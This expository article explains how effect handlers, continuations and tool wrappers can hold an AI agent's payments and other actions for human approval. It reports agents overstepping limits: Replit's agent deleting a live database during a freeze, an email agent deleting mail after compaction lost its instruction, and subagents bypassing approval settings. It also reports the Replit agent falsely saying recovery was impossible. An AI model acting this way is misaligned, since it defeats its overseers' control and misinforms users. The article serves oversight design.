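# Effect handlers and continuations for human oversight of AI agents' actions

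## Agents, tool calls and paused programs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software, so it can take actions as well as write text. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file or paying a bill. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes another action or gives its final answer. A person overseeing the agent needs to be able to stop an action before it takes effect, decide whether it goes ahead, and see afterwards what happened. Two constructs from programming-language research help with stopping actions and deciding on them. An effect handler intercepts a program's requests to the outside world, and a continuation holds the rest of a paused program so that it can run later. Both are older than agents built on language models, and programmers have used them for tasks such as concurrency and backtracking search.

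### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model a list containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the working directory, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, Codex runs it, appends both the request and the output to the list, and sends the whole list back. This repeats until the model replies with a message, which may take hundreds of calls. The harness is the program around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tools and keeps the state.

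A tool call is data, consisting of a function name and some arguments, and nothing happens until a program acts on it. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own": the developer's code reads the arguments, performs the database query or file write, and returns the output with the next request. This code, the harness, controls what happens between the request and the act. An approval gate, a point where execution waits for a person's decision, belongs there. The idea is older than agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access to an object, so that a person has a chance to exercise judgment.

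Developers do not always control the gap between a tool call and its execution. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and says these have usually finished by the time the developer's program sees the call. It also supplies a ready-made loop that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it. In *Tool runner (SDK)*, Anthropic advises developers who need human approval to write the loop themselves instead.

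Waiting is fairly easy when an agent makes single tool calls. Codex sends the full history with every request and does not rely on OpenAI's servers to store the conversation, so the history is most of what needs to be saved during a pause. A harness built this way can save the list of messages, shut down, and reload the list when the answer arrives.

### When the model writes a program

Models increasingly write code that makes many tool calls, instead of requesting them one at a time. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai describe how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, turned its agents' tools into a programming interface and asked the model to write code against it. The agents could then handle more tools, and more complicated ones. Varda and Pai suspect this is because models are trained on a great deal of real code but only a few contrived examples of tool calls. The code acts as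 a plan. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, the documentation for the feature, which the company still labels experimental, a program can loop over results, branch on them and pass values from tool to tool without going back to the model.

The main attraction of calling tools from a script is lower cost. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees kept to their budgets. With single calls, this takes 20 passes through the model and fills its context with thousands of expense lines, whereas one script can do all 20 lookups and return only the names of the people who overspent. On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic found that using scripts cut billed input tokens by roughly 38 percent without changing accuracy. On customer-service tasks with only one or two calls per turn, it raised costs by about 8 percent, so single calls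 are unlikely to disappear.

When a model calls tools from code, a pause for human oversight has to preserve a half-finished program, including its variables and its place in any loop. Anthropic runs the model's code in a sealed-off container. When the code reaches a tool call, it stops mid-line, the developer's program receives the request, and the code continues once a result comes back. If no result arrives within about four minutes, the call fails with a timeout error inside the code, and the model typically tries again. That is long enough for a database query, but not for approval from a manager who is away for several days. Anthropic can restore an idle container for up to 30 days, but that does not keep the pending call open. By contrast, Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists payments among the operations that need human oversight, and describes an approval step that can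 wait for months or longer.

### An invoice that needs approval

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. One arrives for 4,200 dollars, and the model writes this program:

```
entry   = record_invoice(supplier, 4200)
receipt = pay(supplier, 4200)
send_email(supplier, entry, receipt)
```

The first line adds the invoice to the company's ledger. The second pays the supplier. Company policy requires a manager to approve the payment, and approval may take two days. The third line emails a confirmation.

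Each line performs an operation, which is a named request for something outside pure computation. An operation commits when it changes the outside world. When the program reaches the payment, the ledger entry has committed but the payment has not, and the email depends on a receipt that does not exist yet. Keeping the program in memory for two days works only if nobody restarts the server. Rerunning the program from the beginning after the approval enters the invoice in the ledger twice. If the harness discards the program and has the model continue the task, the model may choose a different next step.

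### From exceptions to effect handlers

Exceptions are a common way to interrupt a program and pass control elsewhere. When a function throws an exception, the program jumps to a handler, a block of code that encloses the computation. The function `pay` could throw an exception meaning "this needs approval" before any money moves. But the jump discards the rest of the computation, including the value of `entry` and the fact that an email comes next, so the program cannot resume from that point when the manager agrees on Thursday.

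Language designers once debated whether a program should be able to resume after an exception. According to *Verifying an Effect-Handler-Based Define-by-Run Reverse-Mode AD Library* (de Vilhena and Pottier, 2021), they settled on stopping for good, which seemed easier to reason about and to implement efficiently. Effect handlers make resuming possible again. When a program performs an operation, control passes to the nearest enclosing handler for it, as with an exception. The handler receives the operation's arguments and the continuation, a function that represents the rest of the paused computation. Calling that function with a value resumes the program as if the operation had returned that value. The handler stays in place around the resumed program, so it catches later operations as well.

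At the payment, the continuation amounts to "given a receipt, email the supplier", and it contains the values of `supplier` and `entry`. A handler can keep the continuation and show the manager the proposed payment. If the manager approves, the handler makes the payment and resumes the program with the real receipt. If the manager refuses, the handler can drop the continuation, and the program ends there. OCaml, a general-purpose language with effect handlers, also has a function in *Effect.Deep* that resumes the program by raising an exception at the point where it stopped. The program then has a chance to clean up, for instance by voiding the ledger entry.

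A toy program from de Vilhena and Pottier shows the order of events. It adds the answers to two questions, `ask 2` and `ask 7`, but leaves the answering to the handler. The handler replies with the number plus one, so the program computes 3 + 8 and returns 11. The handler also prints one line before it resumes the program and another after. Each "before" line appears when its question comes up. Calling the continuation runs the rest of the program, so the "after" lines appear only when the whole computation has finished, and in reverse order. Similarly, if an audit entry were written after the resumption, the entry for the payment would appear only once the email had gone out, and a crash in between would lose it.

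*Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang 2025) applies these ideas to Python scripts that call language models. The script names its operations, and the programmer wraps it in a stack of handlers that define what those operations do. The same script can query a live model with one set of handlers and, for testing, read answers from a recorded trace with another. Wang aimed for modularity and speed, and handlers that ran model calls in parallel made one search task about ten times faster. The paper does not address human approval, but swapping handlers in the same way would let a company put an approval step around `pay` without changing the model's code.

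A continuation is one-shot if a program may resume it at most once, and multi-shot if a program may resume it several times. Multi-shot continuations are useful for search, where a program returns to an earlier choice and tries another branch, but they are dangerous around payments. Resuming the invoice program twice from the payment would send two confirmation emails. In a script that pays ten suppliers in turn, resuming a second time from the first payment would pay the other nine again. OCaml raises an error if a program tries to resume a continuation a second time, but this check only protects continuations in a running program's memory. A two-day wait needs something that survives a restart, either a snapshot (the program's execution state saved as bytes) or a replay (running the program again with logged answers), and the one-shot rule does not automatically apply to either.

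### Four questions for an approval mechanism

Whether the manager really controls the payment depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does every consequential call reach the gate?
2. Can the run wait and continue correctly?
3. Does exactly the approved action run, once?
4. Does a true record remain?

Computer security's standard for the gate is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. Anderson (1972) described it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, and required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Any program that runs with the check switched off becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. Anderson's example was a Honeywell operating system that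 suspended the hardware's memory check for most of its own code, which ran to at least 200,000 instructions. The requirement that the check always run is now called complete mediation, and for an agent it means that every consequential action passes through the check. Real harnesses can fall short of this. For example, the sandbox that Bolin describes covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

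Models seem better at respecting a denial than at finishing an approved action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) compared approved and denied versions of the same tasks. None of the 300 denied actions took effect, while the agents completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In a larger set they completed 3,232 of 3,300, leaving about 2 percent unfinished. In one case the model cancelled the first of two items and then asked again about the second, which already had approval. In another it confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. Not every case was a clear fault, since one model stopped to disclose a price difference before going on. An agent has more to keep track of after an approval than after a denial, because it must remember what it may do and what is left to do. With a continuation, the model no longer has to keep track of this, because the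 remaining steps are already in the program. The risk is then that the program was wrong from the start or became outdated while the manager was away.

A manager who approves a payment of 4,200 dollars to one supplier has not approved 4,300 dollars, or the same sum to a different account, so the arguments must stay fixed between the decision and the payment. The payment must also happen only once, which is hard to guarantee. If the bank accepts the payment but the connection drops before the receipt arrives, the harness gets no receipt, just as if the payment had never gone through, and trying again may pay the supplier twice.

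The record has to cover the action as well as the decision. Cloudflare's sample audit table for developers has columns for the workflow, the decision, the person who made it, the time and the reason, but none for the amount or the outcome. The sample code also writes the row before it releases the waiting workflow. An auditor who reads only that table would learn that a manager approved a payment on Thursday, but not that it was for 4,200 dollars or whether the supplier received it.

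## Asking for approval through prompts and wrappers

The company in the invoice example could require approval for payments without new programming-language features. It could tell the model, in the prompt, to ask a manager before paying anyone. Or it could put `pay` behind a wrapper, which is ordinary code that checks each call and passes it on only if the check succeeds. Both approaches are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems. Fifteen let users approve individual actions while the agent ran, and 14 let users write policies for it. These policies are mostly plain-language files that the model reads, and the survey compares relying on them to asking the agent to promise to behave.

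### Telling the model to ask

If the company relies on an instruction alone, the harness runs `pay` whenever the model requests it. The run pauses only if the model writes a message asking for permission instead of requesting the call. The model may not do this because it fails to recognise that the rule covers the action, because it gives more weight to finishing the task, or because the rule is no longer in the text that the harness sends to it.

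In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Lemkin, the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked and had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. The cause is still uncertain, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is only more generated text. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, and he then recovered the data himself.

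Replit responded mainly by changing its software. It began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that limits the agent to planning and chat. Wang, Li and Tian attribute the incident to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production data during development work. If they are right, a more strongly worded freeze instruction would not have removed that access.

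The second case involved OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran on her Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When she tried it on her real inbox in February 2026, it began deleting emails, hundreds of them according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes. These details come from Yue herself, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the case more cautiously, as an attempted deletion that she reported.

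Yue said the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary so that the rest fits within the model's limit. She said the summary omitted her instruction. She had also tried to remove every line in the agent's files that told it to be proactive, but was not sure she had found them all. Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory to get explicit approval in future, but that rule is another instruction and has the same weakness as the first.

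### What compaction does to a rule

Yue's explanation is plausible because researchers have since reproduced the failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave it an inbox and tools for listing, reading and deleting emails, and instructed it not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions.

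The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and it had dropped the rule in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. The researchers then reran the sessions from the same summaries, but repeated the rule in the first new message. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The missing rule therefore accounts for much of the problem, but the agent sometimes broke the rule even when the latest message contained it. In one of the original sessions, the summary had changed the job from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, and a summary like that may well influence the agent more than a reminder does.

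In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models on nine tasks, each of which paired a rule with a later request that would break it. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was available. After one compaction, the models broke the rule 30 percent of the time. Compaction hardly affected rules that models already tend to follow from their training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, but violations rose from zero to 50 percent for rules specific to one organisation, and to 43 percent for a limit on purchases above 100 dollars. An approval rule for invoices is similar to these last two, because models don't learn in training which payments this company wants a manager to see.

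Chen had the harness summarise aggressively, which raised the violation rates. They fell from 28 percent to 7 percent as the summary's allowed length grew from 15 words to 300. When Chen put the rule in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the harness kept that message out of compaction, violations did not rise. Developers who rely on a prompt should do this, but users often give their instructions during the conversation, as Yue did. In real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

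### Training the model to ask

Even when the rule stays in the prompt, the model has to apply it to the right calls. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, measured this in a simulated environment called EffectWorld. Each tool is declared as pure (it only computes), read, write, or destructive. Destructive actions are those that nobody can undo, including deleting data, sending an email, and moving money. By default the model does not receive these declarations. The system prompt instructs it to confirm before any irreversible action, and a scripted user answers when it asks. A verifier then replays the recorded calls and, without needing a second model as a judge, counts each destructive call that did not follow a confirmed proposal.

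Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything. After Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned it on examples that included asking at the right moments, it made no unconfirmed destructive calls on new tasks with the same tools.

The habit of asking for confirmation did not carry over to other tools. In a simulated online shop that neither version had trained on, the original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, while the two main fine-tuned versions made 24 and 37. When the task was to buy something, fine-tuned versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. The original model seems to have had a general habit of asking before a purchase, which fine-tuning replaced with a habit tied to the names of particular office tools.

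Kovalenko and Redchych tried to fix this by writing each tool's effect into its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a difference small enough to be chance, though the share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32 to 50 percent. Another version, trained on extra examples of declining a request when no available tool fitted, got better at declining, but its unconfirmed calls in the shop rose to 64. A version trained on pairs of good and bad actions made 5, but it completed about 17 percentage points fewer of the shopping tasks than a comparable version without that training.

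These models had at most 4 billion parameters, and most of the fine-tuned versions came from a single training run, so the rates are weak evidence about the large models behind commercial agents. The pattern recurred in three other small models, whose unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1 or 2 each to between 6 and 45. Perfect behaviour on the tested tools did not predict behaviour on the next one, which is worrying for a company that adds tools over time. The effect declarations would be more useful in the harness. A verifier can use their labels to count unconfirmed payments afterwards, and a wrapper could use the same labels to hold those payments before they go through.

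### Putting the check in code

A wrapper runs outside the model, so compaction cannot remove it. The simplest kind is a flag on a tool. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, a guide to a platform for building agents, describes how a developer can mark a tool as requiring approval. Whenever the model calls that tool, the agent stops and returns the tool's name and arguments. A hook is more general because the harness runs the developer's function before every tool call, and that function can inspect the arguments. An allow list names the tools that may run without approval. Anthropic's coding agent has a fixed allow list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search. A proxy is a separate program that checks calls between the agent and its tools, so several agents can share one set of rules.

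Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, shows how the pieces fit together. The guide AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* includes a payment example that needs little change to fit the invoice:

```
toolApproval: {
  pay: ({ amount }) =>
    amount > 1000 ? 'user-approval' : undefined
}
```

When the model requests `pay` with an amount of 4,200, the toolkit calls this function with the arguments before it runs the tool. The function can return one of four statuses. If it returns "not applicable" or nothing at all, the toolkit runs the tool normally. "Approved" and "denied" record an automatic decision. "User approval", the result here, makes the toolkit return an approval request to the developer's program instead of paying. That program shows the request to the manager, adds the answer to the list of messages, and calls the agent again with the updated list.

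If the manager approves, the toolkit checks the arguments against the tool's expected format again and reruns the approval rule before it pays. If the company has banned payments since the request was made, the ban overrides the manager's approval. If the manager refuses, `pay` does not run, and the model receives the denial instead of a receipt and can continue. The guide suggests also telling the model not to retry after a denial. Relying on a prompt for this is much less risky than relying on one for the whole approval rule, because a model that ignores it only produces another approval request.

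A denial can also steer the model. In an example from Letta, the model tries to delete all the test data in a database. The reviewer refuses and explains that it should delete only records older than 30 days. The model receives this reason in an error and writes a narrower query, which the harness also stops for approval.

Convenience features can weaken the approval check. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a handler that checks whether a tool is on an allow list, then whether the user has already trusted it, and asks for approval only if neither is true. Trust is off by default, but if a developer turns it on, a manager can approve a call and trust the tool in one reply. The handler then stops asking about that tool for the rest of the session. A manager who trusts `pay` when approving a 4,200-dollar invoice therefore also lets through every later payment in that session, whatever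 the amount or supplier. The developer can prevent this by setting `pay` to always prompt.

A tool's approval setting alone does not determine whether a person will see its calls, because it interacts with other settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can set a custom tool to "always ask", and no allow rule will then approve its calls. But in some permission modes the agent can still approve a call before the developer's own approval function runs. A requirement set by the organisation is stricter and sends the call to that function even in the mode that bypasses permissions.

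### Calls that miss the wrapper

A wrapper checks only the calls that pass through it, and some consequential calls bypass it even when nobody is attacking the system. For example, the AI SDK's approvals cover tools that the toolkit itself runs, but not tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web search. A developer who needs approval for such an action has to replace the provider's tool with one that runs locally.

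Delegation can also bypass approval. Agents often start other agents to handle part of a task, but approval settings usually belong to one agent or session, so the child begins with its own settings unless the code that starts it copies the parent's. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a language for agent systems, collects public issue reports, including a case of this in Goose, an open-source agent. The parent session required approval for sensitive tools, but the child started in automatic mode and ran them without asking the parent's user. A maintainer acknowledged the bug. Users of the code editor Cursor found something similar with Ask mode, which should only read. In the forum thread *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, a subagent had connected to a MySQL database and run requests. A reply agreed that the restriction should cover subagents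 and mentioned similar reports. The AI SDK's documentation states that a subagent's tools cannot use the SDK's approval setting.

Tan and colleagues cite two more reports that show the problem with informal limits. In one, a Codex subagent assigned a read-only review of a code change generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the repository. Anyone checking only the repository would have concluded that the subagent had changed nothing. A contributor to the project classified this as model behaviour. In the other report, a user of the coding assistant aider wanted to see a proposed patch before deciding on it. The option to show differences also changed the files, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch at all, so neither approach let the user review the patch before it was applied. Such reports establish that these gaps exist in real products, but not how often users encounter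 them.

Many agents get tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. The specification states that a person should be able to deny tool calls, but not whether the application or the server must ask. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code on both sides. Of 41 popular open-source applications and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default, including all 16 development kits. Twelve of those 16 offer an approval option or a hook, but the developer has to set it up. The researchers also estimated that 90 percent of destructive server tools in the official registry ask for no confirmation. Some servers leave confirmation out because their developers expect the application to handle it. One mapping server, for example, skips its own check by default for this reason.

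Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in their study and found that, under default settings, 60.7 percent of the pairs would run the tool without enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they assessed from documentation, lowered the share to 47.5 percent. These figures do not measure how often real calls go unapproved, since users can switch approval on and some combinations are much more common than others.

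An approval step needs an answer from outside the model, but some of the apparent safeguards were really prompts. For example, a server may refuse to delete anything unless the call includes an argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model itself fills in. In one set of tests where the user had asked for a deletion, a DeepSeek model supplied the confirmation on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without checking with the user.

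The default for unknown tools makes a large difference to how many actions run without approval. In the AI SDK, a list of rules for named tools doesn't cover tools added later, so those run automatically. The developer can avoid this by writing one rule for all tools that requires approval for any unfamiliar one. The Strands handler requests approval for every tool that is not on its allow list, so forgetting to classify a new tool causes an extra question instead of an unapproved payment. Yao and colleagues estimate that if every application asked for approval unless a tool's own labels marked it as safe, the unapproved share of their sampled pairs would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. The remaining 5.4 percent comes from destructive tools wrongly labeled as harmless.

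The drawback is that users would face many more questions. For harmless tools that looked destructive, the application would ask the user in 82.6 percent of pairs, up from 32.5 percent. Wang, Li and Tian note that a single request to restructure some code can already trigger dozens of approval prompts, and that people who face too many tend to click through them. The gate therefore needs a careful allow list, which saves the manager's attention for the payments.

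### When a wrapper is enough

For many agents, a wrapper with a cautious default is enough to handle approval. Suppose an agent makes one tool call at a time, the harness runs every tool itself, and only a few tools can do damage. A developer can add a check in a few lines of the harness's existing language, and colleagues can review it without learning about effect handlers. Waiting for approval is also simple, because the harness only has to save the list of messages. A new language would be hard to justify for an agent like this.

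This arrangement works less well when the model writes the three-line invoice program and submits it as one call to a code-running tool. With a wrapper around that tool, the manager can only approve or reject the whole program. To let the manager decide on the payment alone, the developer has to wrap `pay` inside the environment where the code runs. An ordinary wrapper there receives the function's name and arguments but no continuation, so it cannot save the rest of the program until the manager answers. Code can also act without calling a wrapped function, for example by starting a shell command.

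## How an effect handler intercepts a tool call

Plotkin and Pretnar developed effect handlers by generalising exception handlers, first in a 2009 version and then in *Handling Algebraic Effects* (2013). They treated raising an exception as one operation among many, alongside reading input and writing to memory. Every operation has a type for its arguments and a type for its answer. An exception has no possible answer, so its handler can never resume the program. A payment's answer is the receipt, so its handler can resume the program with that.

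### The reduction rule

Researchers define handlers with reduction rules, which state how a program changes in one step of execution. Zhang and Myers (2019), in *Abstraction-Safe Effect Handlers via Tunneling*, give a version of the main rule that looks like this in simplified notation:

```
handle E[op(v)] with H  →  M[x := v, k := (y ↦ handle E[y] with H)]
```

The symbols have the following meanings:

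- `op(v)` is an operation with its arguments, such as `pay(supplier, 4200)`.
- `E[ ]` is the evaluation context, which is everything inside the handler that still has to run, with a hole where the operation's answer will go.
- `H` is the handler, a set of clauses. Its clause for this operation has the form `op(x), k -> M`, where `M` is code that can use the names `x` and `k`.
- `M[x := v, k := ...]` is that code with the actual arguments in place of `x` and the continuation in place of `k`.
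- `y ↦ handle E[y] with H` is the continuation. It takes an answer `y`, puts it in the hole, and runs the rest of the program inside the same handler.

The rule applies only if `E` contains no nearer handler for the same operation. Once the program has finished, a second rule reduces `handle v with H` to `v`.

*No value restriction is needed for algebraic effects and handlers* (2016) uses the term "deep" for a handler that is included in the continuation it captures, so resuming the continuation reinstalls the handler. A shallow handler is not included. In a script that pays ten suppliers, a shallow approval handler would intercept the first payment and miss the other nine, unless its author remembered to reinstall it each time. Deep handlers are therefore the safer default for approvals.

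Here is the invoice program inside an approval handler:

```
handle
    entry   = record_invoice(supplier, 4200)
    receipt = pay(supplier, 4200)
    send_email(supplier, entry, receipt)
with
    pay(payee, amount), k ->
        if manager_approves(payee, amount):
            k(pay(payee, amount))
        else:
            "payment refused"
```

The handler has no clause for `record_invoice`, so that operation goes to another handler further out, which belongs to the harness. It writes the ledger entry and resumes the program with the entry's number, say 118. The program then reaches `pay`, and the rule applies. The arguments `v` are the supplier and 4,200. The context `E` is what remains of the program:

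```
receipt = [ ]
send_email(supplier, 118, receipt)
```

The clause now runs in place of the whole `handle` block. If the manager approves, the clause performs `pay`. This second `pay` does not trigger another approval request, because the clause runs outside its own handler. It goes to the harness's handler, which has the connection to the bank. When the receipt comes back, the clause calls `k` to put it in the hole, and the program sends the email. If the manager refuses, the clause ends without calling `k`, and the harness receives the text "payment refused" as the result of the block.

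### What the handler can do with the payment

The clause for `pay` can end in several ways, depending on what it does with `k`:

```
k(pay(payee, amount))     make the payment and resume
k(pay(payee, 4000))       make an edited payment and resume
k(sample_receipt)         resume with a simulated result
"payment refused"         discard the continuation
```

Editing the payment can leave the rest of the program with the wrong amount. Suppose the manager notices an agreed discount and changes the amount to 4,000 dollars. The program has already entered 4,200 in the ledger, and the continuation still holds the values from before the change. The handler can choose the value `pay` returns, but it cannot change other variables in the continuation. An edit is safe only if nothing before or after the payment depends on the original amount. Otherwise the manager should refuse, and the model should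 write a new program.

A simulated result is useful for rehearsing the program without moving any money. The handlers must also simulate the later operations, or the supplier will get a real email about a payment that never happened. The simulated results must be consistent too. If the model's program checks the bank balance after paying and the simulation returns the old balance, the program may take a branch it would never take in reality. Plotkin and Pretnar addressed this problem in general terms. They described operations by equations as well as types, and called a handler correct only if it satisfies those equations. They also showed that there may be no algorithm for deciding whether a given handler is correct. Their own language permits any handler and leaves correctness to others, such as the programmer or the compiler.

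A model that makes single tool calls can read a denial and change its plan, but the next line of the invoice program requires a receipt. Resuming the program with the word "denied" would at best cause an error and at worst put that word in an email to the supplier. The handler can avoid this by discarding the continuation, which needs no special command because the program stops if the clause never calls `k`. A handler in Zhang and Myers prints the first eight numbers from a tree, then stops the traversal by not resuming it. Stopping unless `k` is called is also a safe default for approvals, because no payment goes out if a programmer forgets a case and the clause ends without paying or calling `k`.

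A program that stops this way may leave things unfinished. In the example, ledger entry 118 remains although nobody has paid the invoice. A program that had opened a file or a connection to the bank would never reach the line that closes it. *Soundly Handling Linearity* (Tang, Hillerström and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in languages whose type systems check that a program uses each such resource exactly once. Those checks assume that every continuation runs exactly once, but handlers can discard a continuation or run it several times. An approval handler that refuses payments therefore needs a way to clean up, such as resuming the program with an exception, which OCaml allows.

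### Why the order of handlers matters

Programs usually run inside several nested handlers. An operation passes through any handler that has no clause for it and goes to the nearest one that does. When an outer handler catches an operation, the continuation it receives includes the inner handlers that the operation passed through. The approval handler is therefore still in place after the harness has answered `record_invoice`.

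In Wang's small Python example, one handler handles the operation `log` by printing the message, and another prints the date and then performs `log` again. When the date handler is on the inside, it prints the date, and the second `log` goes to the outer handler, which prints the message. If the programmer swapped them, the message handler would catch `log` first and not pass it on, so no date would appear.

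The order of the handlers affects what a manager gets to decide. Suppose the harness also has a retry handler, which performs `pay` again if the bank does not respond. If the retry handler is nearer the program than the approval handler, the manager has to answer again for every retry. If it is nearer the bank, one approval covers all the attempts. A logging handler on the program's side of the approval step receives every proposed payment, including those the manager refuses, while one on the bank's side receives only approved payments.

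For oversight, the approval handler is best placed directly inside the handler that connects to the bank. Any handler closer to the program may change the arguments, for instance by converting euros to dollars, and the manager should see the figures that the bank will receive. This position also limits the harm from a mistake in an inner handler. An inner handler that catches `pay` and does not pass it on can return a false receipt, but it cannot move money unless it has its own access to the bank.

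An alternative is to have one component consult every policy before anything happens. *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) describes a Java system in which each policy only suggests a response to an action. Another policy can collect these suggestions and follow the most restrictive one, so a permissive policy cannot stop a strict one from being applied. The method that makes a suggestion must have no side effects, because the system might not follow the suggestion. Effect handlers don't separate suggesting from acting, since a clause can act as soon as it receives the operation. A company with many overlapping rules could combine them as Polymer does, in one approval handler, instead of stacking a handler for each.

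### Operations caught by the wrong handler

The nearest handler is sometimes one that the programmer did not know about. Suppose the model's program uses a library function, `process_all`, which applies a given function to each invoice in a folder. The library has an operation `confirm` for its own minor questions, such as whether to read a large file, and a handler that always answers yes:

```
process_all(invoices, f):
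    handle
        for inv in invoices:
            if confirm("Read " + inv.file + "?"): f(inv)
    with
        confirm(question), k -> k(yes)
```

The harness also has a handler for `confirm`, which sends the question to the manager. The model's program passes in a function that calls `confirm("Pay this invoice?")` before transferring the money. This call happens while `process_all` is running, so the nearest handler is the library's. That handler answers yes, and the program transfers the money without the manager ever seeing the question. The failure comes from combining the library and the model's program, neither of which contains an obvious error.

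Zhang and Myers call this accidental handling, and demonstrate it with two versions of a function that counts the items in a tree that pass a test supplied by the caller. One version uses an iterator, which performs an operation called `yield` for each item. The other calls itself on each branch and uses no operations. The two should be interchangeable, and both pass the type checker. But if the caller's test also performs `yield` for another purpose, the first version intercepts that `yield` and counts an extra item, while the second lets it through to the caller. Zhang, Salvaneschi and Myers (2020) attribute the problem to the usual way operations travel outward, which lets a function intercept operations from a function its caller passed to it.

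The remedy that Zhang and Myers propose is tunnelling, in which a handler can catch only the operations that the code around it could know about from its own text. The compiler chooses the handler for each operation from the place where the programmer wrote it. If a function performs `confirm`, the compiler gives it a hidden extra parameter, `h`, for the handler that will answer:

```
f = [h](inv) -> if h.confirm("Pay this invoice?"): transfer(inv)

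process_all(invoices, f[manager_handler])
```

In the second line, the compiler fills in the nearest handler in the surrounding text, which is the manager's. Each handler gets a unique label when the program enters its block. When `f` performs `confirm`, the language looks for the block with the manager's label, not the nearest block that handles `confirm`, so the question passes through `process_all` to the manager's handler. The library's own questions still go to the library's handler, and the programmer does not have to write anything differently.

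Tying a function to a handler makes a new error possible. A program could store `f[manager_handler]` in a variable and call it after the manager's block has ended, when the handler no longer has a paused computation to return to. To prevent this, Zhang and Myers treat the right to use a handler as a capability, and their type system rejects programs in which the capability outlives the block. They proved with the Coq proof assistant that the type system is sound and that callers can no longer tell whether a function uses handlers internally. *Tracking Captured Variables in Types* (2021) also treats a handler as introducing a capability, and its type system records in each function's type which capabilities the function uses.

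Other designs keep the search for the nearest handler and have the programmer mark the operations that should skip a handler. *Abstracting Effect Systems for Algebraic Effect Handlers* (2024) lists these marks, called lift coercions, alongside tunnelling and the closely related lexically scoped handlers, which also tie operations to handlers through the program's text. Marks are a poor fit for an approval step because its safety would depend on a library author having added them, and the author in the example didn't know about the manager.

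Tunnelling protects against accidental interception, but not against a program that deliberately sets up its own handler. If the model writes a block that answers `confirm` with an automatic yes and calls `confirm` inside it, the model's handler is also the nearest one in the text. The harness can reduce this risk by guarding the payment itself, so that even if model-written code answers its own `confirm` calls, a real payment still has to go through the harness's `pay` handler. Effect types can partly check, before the program runs, whether any call can avoid that handler.

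### Comparison with a blocking wrapper

A sceptic could object that all this machinery does the job of an ordinary function. Many approval handlers end by calling `k` exactly once, as in this clause:

```
pay(x), k -> k(check_and_pay(x))
```

Here `check_and_pay` waits for the manager, pays, and returns the receipt `r`. The reduction rule gives the following steps:

```
handle E[pay(v)] with H
  →  k(check_and_pay(v))
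  →  k(r)
  →  handle E[r] with H
```

Suppose the harness has no handler and replaces `pay` with a wrapper that calls `check_and_pay`. The program goes from `E[pay(v)]` to `E[check_and_pay(v)]` and then to `E[r]`. The manager answers the same question, the bank makes the same payment, and the program continues with the same receipt, so the continuation made no difference. The objection holds for handlers of this kind, which probably cover most approvals that arrive within a few minutes.

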